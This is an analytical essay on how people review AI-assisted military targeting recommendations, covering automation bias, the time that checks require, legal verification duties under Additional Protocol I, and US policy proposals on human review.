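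Fok and Weld would worry less about unfaithful explanations than most people. In their view, such an explanation is good enough for a single decision if it helps someone verify the answer. If it cites radio intercepts, the analyst can open them and check whether they point to a headquarters, even if the model's recommendation was based on something else. Faithfulness matters more over many decisions. If engineers believe that the model relies on radio traffic when it actually tends to agree with commanders, they will not fix that tendency, and operators will not know to watch for it.

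### Telling operators how reliable the system is

If explanations don't reliably expose mistakes, operators could instead get figures on how often the system is right. They need the figure for current conditions, because a single average is not much use. Suppose software identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent of the time in dust, and one day in five is dusty. Its average is 88 percent, which understates its accuracy on a clear day and greatly overstates it on a dusty one.

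Researchers have tested the effect of giving people reliability figures for simulated combat-identification aids, which are meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. In at least one such experiment, telling participants how reliable the aid was helped them rely on it appropriately. Results for decision aids in general conflict, and in some experiments people trusted a system too much or too little even when they knew how likely it was to be right.

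A reliability figure from one place can be wrong in another. Suppose the transponder fails to answer for one friendly soldier in ten. If 50 of the 100 people a soldier meets are friends and 50 are enemies, 55 will give no answer, and five of those, or 9 percent, will be friends. If 90 of the 100 are friends, 19 will give no answer, and nine of those, or nearly half, will be friends. The transponders fail equally often in both places, but a person who gives no answer is about five times as likely to be a friend in the second. Civilians have no transponders, so they would give no answer either.

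Operators may also be slow to act on differences in reliability. American researchers gave 22 drone operators a target-identification system that was either highly reliable or unreliable. The difference affected the operators' trust less than the researchers had expected, and fatigue also seemed to matter. The sample was too small to give a good estimate of the effect's size.

People may also respond to a false claim of reliability, as the West Point cadets did. In the nine-country survey by Horowitz and Kahn, participants were more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser in terms that inspired confidence. The description made less difference to people who distrusted AI in general, and those who had done well in the practice rounds were usually less willing to change their answers. If a manufacturer's figures come from tests in clear weather on undisguised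 vehicles, an operator who follows them carefully in a war will trust the system too much.

Seeing a system make mistakes can make people usefully cautious, but they can also overreact. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review, describes an older experiment in which people who saw a decision aid make mistakes later distrusted it even when it was reliable. They relied on it more if someone had explained why it might err. Such an explanation can be more useful than reasons for a single recommendation, because the operator learns which cases to doubt. It would complement training that lets people see the system fail, which made the Berlin students more careful than a warning had.

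Live confidence displays go further by giving a new figure for each recommendation. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh favour measuring and displaying how much a system deserves trust, because explanations that people study afterwards do not suit urgent work (*From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, 2026). Their paper concerns headsets and similar displays for soldiers, police and rescue teams, and Wilchek works for a US Army research centre.

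A live confidence score helps only if it is accurate. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 63 percent of verdicts when the model's certainty was high and 47 percent when it was low. The researchers had chosen claims for which the confident verdicts were wrong as often as the uncertain ones, so the score changed people's decisions without improving them. Before adding a confidence display, an army should compare past scores with what turned out to be true, and repeat the comparison whenever the software or the enemy's methods change.

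Some decisions have no reliability figure. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibrated trust requires a correct answer to compare the advice with. There is a correct answer to whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, but not to whether destroying it today is worth the risk to the family next door, because that depends on the commander's aims and on how the war develops. An operator who sees a 95 percent reliability figure for the launcher's identification may place unwarranted trust in the software's ranking of it as the most urgent target.

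### Judging before seeing the advice

Operators who are given reliability figures or explanations already know the machine's answer. Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to have operators commit to a judgement before seeing it, as the West Point cadets did. According to Mishra and colleagues, this reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. It does not always prevent over-reliance, since radiologists who judged first still gave up many correct readings.

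Recording operators' first answers also makes it possible to measure how the advice affects their decisions. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who monitor drones for cyberattacks, recorded their decisions before and after they saw the software's explanations. Its measures separate people who correct a mistake from people who abandon a right answer. If 20 analysts change their minds after reading an explanation, an army that knows the right answers can find out whether the explanation helped 15 and misled five, or the reverse.

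Fok and Weld describe a different design in which the software makes no recommendation, but presents the evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the person to decide. For a building, the screen might show guards and a radio mast under "military", and a painted yard and a business listing under "civilian". The analyst would at least see the case for a civilian building. The software could still omit evidence, and an army that wants thousands of targets may not like a tool that doesn't recommend any.

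These methods all require time and skilled people. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, writes for the Modern War Institute that commanders have less time to grasp a system's logic as armies try to decide faster than their enemies. He adds that armies rarely pair a system with someone expert enough to audit its output. An analyst who does not know what a weapons store looks like from above will struggle to make a useful first judgement and will not get much from the explanation.

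## How much checking time allows and the law requires

Checking 1,000 recommendations for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, or a day's work for about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, the time B. said he spent, one person could check all 1,000 in under six hours.

The table applies invented checking times to the reported pace of recent campaigns.

| Campaign | Targets per day | Analysts needed at 20 minutes each | Analysts needed at two hours each | Total work at 20 seconds each |
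|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, first 35 days | 429 | 18 | 107 | 2.4 hours |
| United States in Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 | 42 | 250 | 5.6 hours |
| United States and Israel in Iran, 40 days | 425 | 18 | 106 | 2.4 hours |

The last row uses a figure of 17,000 targets from Airwars, which calls that pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict", according to Just Security. Real workloads would be larger because analysts also have to check the recommendations they reject.

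Even so, armies with thousands of intelligence staff could find 18 analysts, or 42 on the busiest day. At an assumed $100 an hour, 20-minute checks of 1,000 targets would cost about $33,000, while a single Tomahawk missile costs around $2 million. People who know the area, the language and the enemy's equipment are harder to find, and an army can't train them in the week before a war.

Neither army has said how many people reviewed its targets, so outsiders can't work out how long the average review took. Elliott's estimate of ten Israeli lawyers for 36 targets an hour would allow nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, if the lawyers did nothing else. ProPublica reported that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk to one person. With 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, that person would have had 29 seconds for each, and the former team of ten just under five minutes.

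Checking people takes longer than checking buildings. At 20 minutes each, 50 analysts would have needed about a month to review the 37,000 people reportedly on Lavender's list. At two hours each, which is more realistic for establishing whether someone belongs to an armed group, they would have needed six months. Few commanders would wait that long in a war, but the army did not have to attack everyone on the list.

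### Which targets can wait

Many of the targets struck on the first day in Iran had probably been on American lists for years, so the 333 hours of checking did not have to fit into that day. One analyst could have done it in 42 working days. Some of the checks would have been two months old by the time of the strike, so someone would have had to look at those sites again. But comparing two recent pictures should take less time than working out from scratch what a building is for.

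Other targets leave much less time. A mobile launcher may drive away within minutes, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about one minute to decide. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call this an inherent scarcity of time and contrast it with scarcity that commanders induce.

Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as their example of inherent scarcity. A missile typically reaches its target less than 30 minutes after launch, and leaders must decide in that time whether the attack is real. Supporters of AI expect faster detection to give leaders longer to think, but Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders may spend the extra minutes checking the detection. A system with an excellent average record can still be wrong about the launch in question, and it can make mistakes that no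 human observer would. If software detects a launch three minutes sooner but leaders need four minutes to confirm the warning, they have one minute less to decide. This assumes that warnings from the older system needed less checking, which may not be true.

Amoroso and colleagues use Gaza as their example of induced scarcity. They cite testimony to +972 Magazine that Israel's output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that the work felt "like a factory". At 20 minutes each, 100 targets a day would keep only about four analysts busy, so on that figure analysts did not have to hurry just because there were so many targets. The source complained about how superiors measured the work, saying "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Amoroso and colleagues add that an operator who wrongly overrides the software will get the blame, whereas one who accepts bad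 advice can blame the software.

Often only part of a recommendation is urgent. When tracking software reports that a wanted man has come home, he may leave again within the hour. But an analyst could have established his identity and his role in the armed group before anyone started tracking him, which would leave the hour for confirming that he is there and finding out who is with him. Analysts can't do such checks in advance on a launcher that nobody knew about until it appeared on a road.

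More time doesn't overcome every obstacle to checking. If cloud covers a site or the enemy jams the link to a drone, extra time won't help an analyst unless the weather clears or the army can send another sensor. Secrecy between units can also prevent a check, and it is harder to notice. One unit may have an informant's report that a building has become a clinic but lack permission to share it with the targeting staff, who won't ask for it because they don't know it exists.

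Fatigue uses up time too. If tired analysts need 30 minutes for a 20-minute check, 1,000 targets require 63 people instead of 42.

### What the law requires a reviewer to do

The main written rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. The duty therefore applies to planners who rely on a target file as well as to the commander, and it lasts as long as someone can still stop the weapon.

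Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. The Protocol does not define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

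An accuracy rate isn't enough to determine whether there is doubt about a particular person. If nine in ten people on a list are militants, any given name has a one in ten chance of belonging to a civilian, which most people would call doubt. States have not agreed on a percentage, and a commander might argue that soldiers act on weaker evidence in every war. However much doubt the law allows, the army must first do the checking it has time for. If ten minutes with an intercepted call would show which man is the militant, and the army has ten minutes, it must check the call.

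The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary international law, meaning rules that states follow because they consider them binding, still applies to all three. A 2005 International Committee of the Red Cross study of customary law includes the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, and both the United States and Israel accept that they must take feasible precautions.

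The presumption of civilian status has been more controversial. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained one. A July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, concludes that commanders need a better technical understanding of these systems and must take enough time to verify the targets they generate. In a later Lieber Institute post, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, she writes that the reported 20-second reviews, even if they occurred only occasionally, could not comply with the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants "under any circumstances".

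A twenty-second review might be long enough if an officer only had to confirm the last detail of a file that a colleague had verified the day before, but the officers said no colleague had done so. The reported check was legally weak because it covered only the target's sex, and spending longer on that one fact would not have fixed this.

### The dispute over what is "feasible"

States commonly define feasible precautions as those that are practicable given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Lawyers disagree about how that standard applies when an army acquires faster tools.

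On one reading, the law requires an army to do more checking to protect civilians as its tools get faster. An army that can compare a target with this week's satellite image in ten seconds can hardly call the comparison impracticable. An army with Maven would therefore have to check more than one with paper maps.

The same reasoning might extend to facial recognition. Software could compare a drone's footage of the man entering a house with a photograph of the wanted militant. This would take seconds and might reveal that a relative was carrying the militant's phone. Andersin thinks the technology can make identification more accurate and help armies obey the law, depending on the conditions.

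But the software returns only a probability, and false matches are more likely with the poor light, movement and awkward angles common in Gaza. It also can't tell whether the man has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. The Lieber Institute post cites whistleblowers who said that biometric systems at checkpoints had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. Andersin also argues that forcing people to undergo such scans may violate the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids coercing civilians to obtain information.

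On the other reading, the standard depends on the circumstances, including the tempo of the fighting. A drone that spends an hour watching one house can't watch another, and a delay may give a missile crew time to fire. David Deptula doubts, for similar reasons, that checks developed for counter-insurgency would suit a war with China. An army facing hundreds of launchers a day could not give each one the attention that American forces once gave to a single house in Afghanistan.

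A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal took a position between the two. Its 2000 report called the duty to verify high but not absolute. Commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets and direct their forces to use the technical means available, but they have some discretion over which resources to use and how. The report supports the view that an army has to use the tools it owns, but doesn't require it to use every tool on every target.

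The same report recommended no criminal investigation into the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. American planners had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not contain the embassy's current location. The committee reasoned that the aircrew and the senior leaders had both acted on wrong information from others. The United States paid compensation, which a state can owe even if no individual committed a crime. If prosecutors applied the committee's reasoning to Minab, where the target record was also out of date, they might not hold any individual criminally responsible, although the reported warnings about old data would make ignorance a weaker excuse.

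### Whether an army may rely on a shortage of time that it created

Most lawyers would accept that an unexpected attack leaves less time for checking. Whether an army can justify less checking by a lack of time that its own software, staffing and schedule created is more disputed.

Suppose planners schedule 1,000 strikes for the first day of a war and assign ten analysts to check them. If each check takes 20 minutes, the analysts can check 240 targets in an eight-hour day, which leaves 760 unchecked. Article 57 applies to the people who plan an attack, and these planners chose both the number of targets and the number of analysts. Because the rule is meant to protect civilians, it would be strange if the shortage of analysts excused the missing checks, since an army could then lighten its legal duty by dismissing analysts or buying software that finds targets faster.

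The planners can reasonably reply that speed can have military value and that the definition of feasible includes military considerations. Perhaps 200 of the targets are radars and launchers that could shoot down aircraft that night. The ten analysts could check those and 40 others on the first day, then finish the remaining 760 in just over three more days. The commander may object that by then the enemy will have emptied its warehouses and moved its headquarters.

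Some targets justify hurrying, but the urgency has to apply to the particular target. A large fixed installation that will still be useful to the enemy next week does not justify the same hurry as a radar. A fair test is what the army would have lost by waiting for analysts to check the target before striking it. No international court appears to have decided the question for AI-assisted targeting, and armies rarely publish enough about a target for outsiders to apply the test.

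Amoroso and colleagues would give little weight to the planners' reply. They argue that existing law can be read as requiring meaningful human control over decision-support systems, and that law and ethics require armies to resist their desire for speed. They also argue that Israel knew Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and so accepted that it would almost certainly attack people it could not lawfully target.

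The argument from certainty would rule out almost any large campaign, because an army that is right about 99 percent of its targets is still virtually certain to be wrong about at least one target in a list of 1,000. The law of war tolerates honest mistakes that a feasible check would not have found. Amoroso and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise the checks themselves. If the officers' testimony is accurate, the army knew roughly how many people on the list did not belong there and ordered a review that could find very few of them.

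### What current rules say about human review

The main American policy on human control is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive covers weapons, so it largely leaves out software that writes a target list for a person to approve.

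A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still applies.

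CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the updated directive should count software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* would keep the directive's structure and tighten its definitions. Treating the software as a weapon would subject it to more testing and review before use, but would not by itself give an analyst more time to check each target.

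The defence bills for 2027 have the same limitation. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House version keeps the House committee's plan to extend the directive to targeting software. The Senate version would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility". As Just Security explains, they would have to be able to intervene in or stop the use of force, ensure that it is legal and understand the context in which the system operates.

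The Senate bill would also sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need, and train staff to question and override them. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The office that tests the systems may struggle to do so properly because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

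Just Security finds that none of the proposals deals with the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations. An analyst with 29 seconds per target could be trained and fully authorized to override the system, yet still lack the time to find a reason to do so. A separate bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton comes closer to addressing this problem. It would have the Pentagon study how AI affects its users' skills and performance, and in what conditions it makes them better or worse. The study could provide evidence for setting a sensible minimum review time.

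Some former officers worry more that restrictions will stay in place after the technology has improved enough to make them unnecessary. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but that the hard part would be loosening restrictions promptly as the technology improves. A fixed review time would be especially likely to become outdated, because better software might do in two minutes what now takes an analyst 20.

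International commitments are even less specific about time. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI calls for training, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. It isn't legally binding, and a government could meet the training commitment and still assign operators more targets than they have time to check.

Drafts negotiated at the UN in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also included measures against automation bias. The negotiations concern autonomous weapons, so decision-support systems such as Gospel and Maven fall largely outside them. Article 36, a British campaign group, called on states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at the convention's 2026 review conference, and to give specific attention to AI-led targeting systems. It says the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation".

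### The hearing of 16 September 2026

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance, a research group. The commission is a bipartisan body of House members that examines human rights issues but can't pass legislation.

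Nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a poor opportunity to learn how many people review Maven's recommendations or how long they take. Those facts would confirm or refute the witnesses' warning, and the committees that write the defence bills are better placed to demand them.

### Minimum review times, second reviewers and caps

A minimum review time is the most direct remedy for 20-second checks. Software could enforce a 20-minute minimum, for example, by rejecting earlier approvals. But an analyst could open ten files at once and approve them all when the time was up. The rule would also require the same review time for a tank in an open field as for a house on a crowded street. Requiring the analyst to name an independent source and its date would be better, since someone could later check whether the source supported the choice of target.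 Either rule would need an exception for incoming missiles and for targets about to escape.

Two-person review would double the work for 1,000 targets to 667 hours, or a day's work for 84 people. Its benefit depends on what the second person looks at. Suppose 100 of the targets are wrong and the first analyst catches 70. An equally good second analyst who searches different sources would catch 21 of the remaining 30, while one who only reads the first analyst's file might catch six. Each analyst may also check less carefully, expecting the other to catch any mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues recommend distributing responsibility clearly within the command. This could help here if one analyst were accountable for checking the target's identity and the other for checking its present use.

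An army could cap its daily targets at the number its analysts can properly check. With 18 analysts and 20 minutes per target, the cap would be 432 targets a day, close to the average pace in Gaza and Iran. To strike 1,000 in a day, commanders would have to check more of them in advance or train more analysts. A cap wouldn't limit the enemy's attacks. An exception for urgent threats would solve much of this problem, but commanders who had reached the cap would be tempted to call everything urgent. A cap also doesn't limit how much harm each strike does, since one target may be a lone truck and another a block of flats.

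Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany propose limits on harm instead. Under one version, the law would presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Under another, armies could endanger civilians only when striking high-value targets. Unlike better verification, these limits would restrain an army even if every target were lawful. However, states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender might place more of its forces among civilians to push the expected harm above the threshold. Armies can also treat a fixed limit as permission to cause harm up to that number, as reportedly happened with the limits that two of the Lavender officers described.
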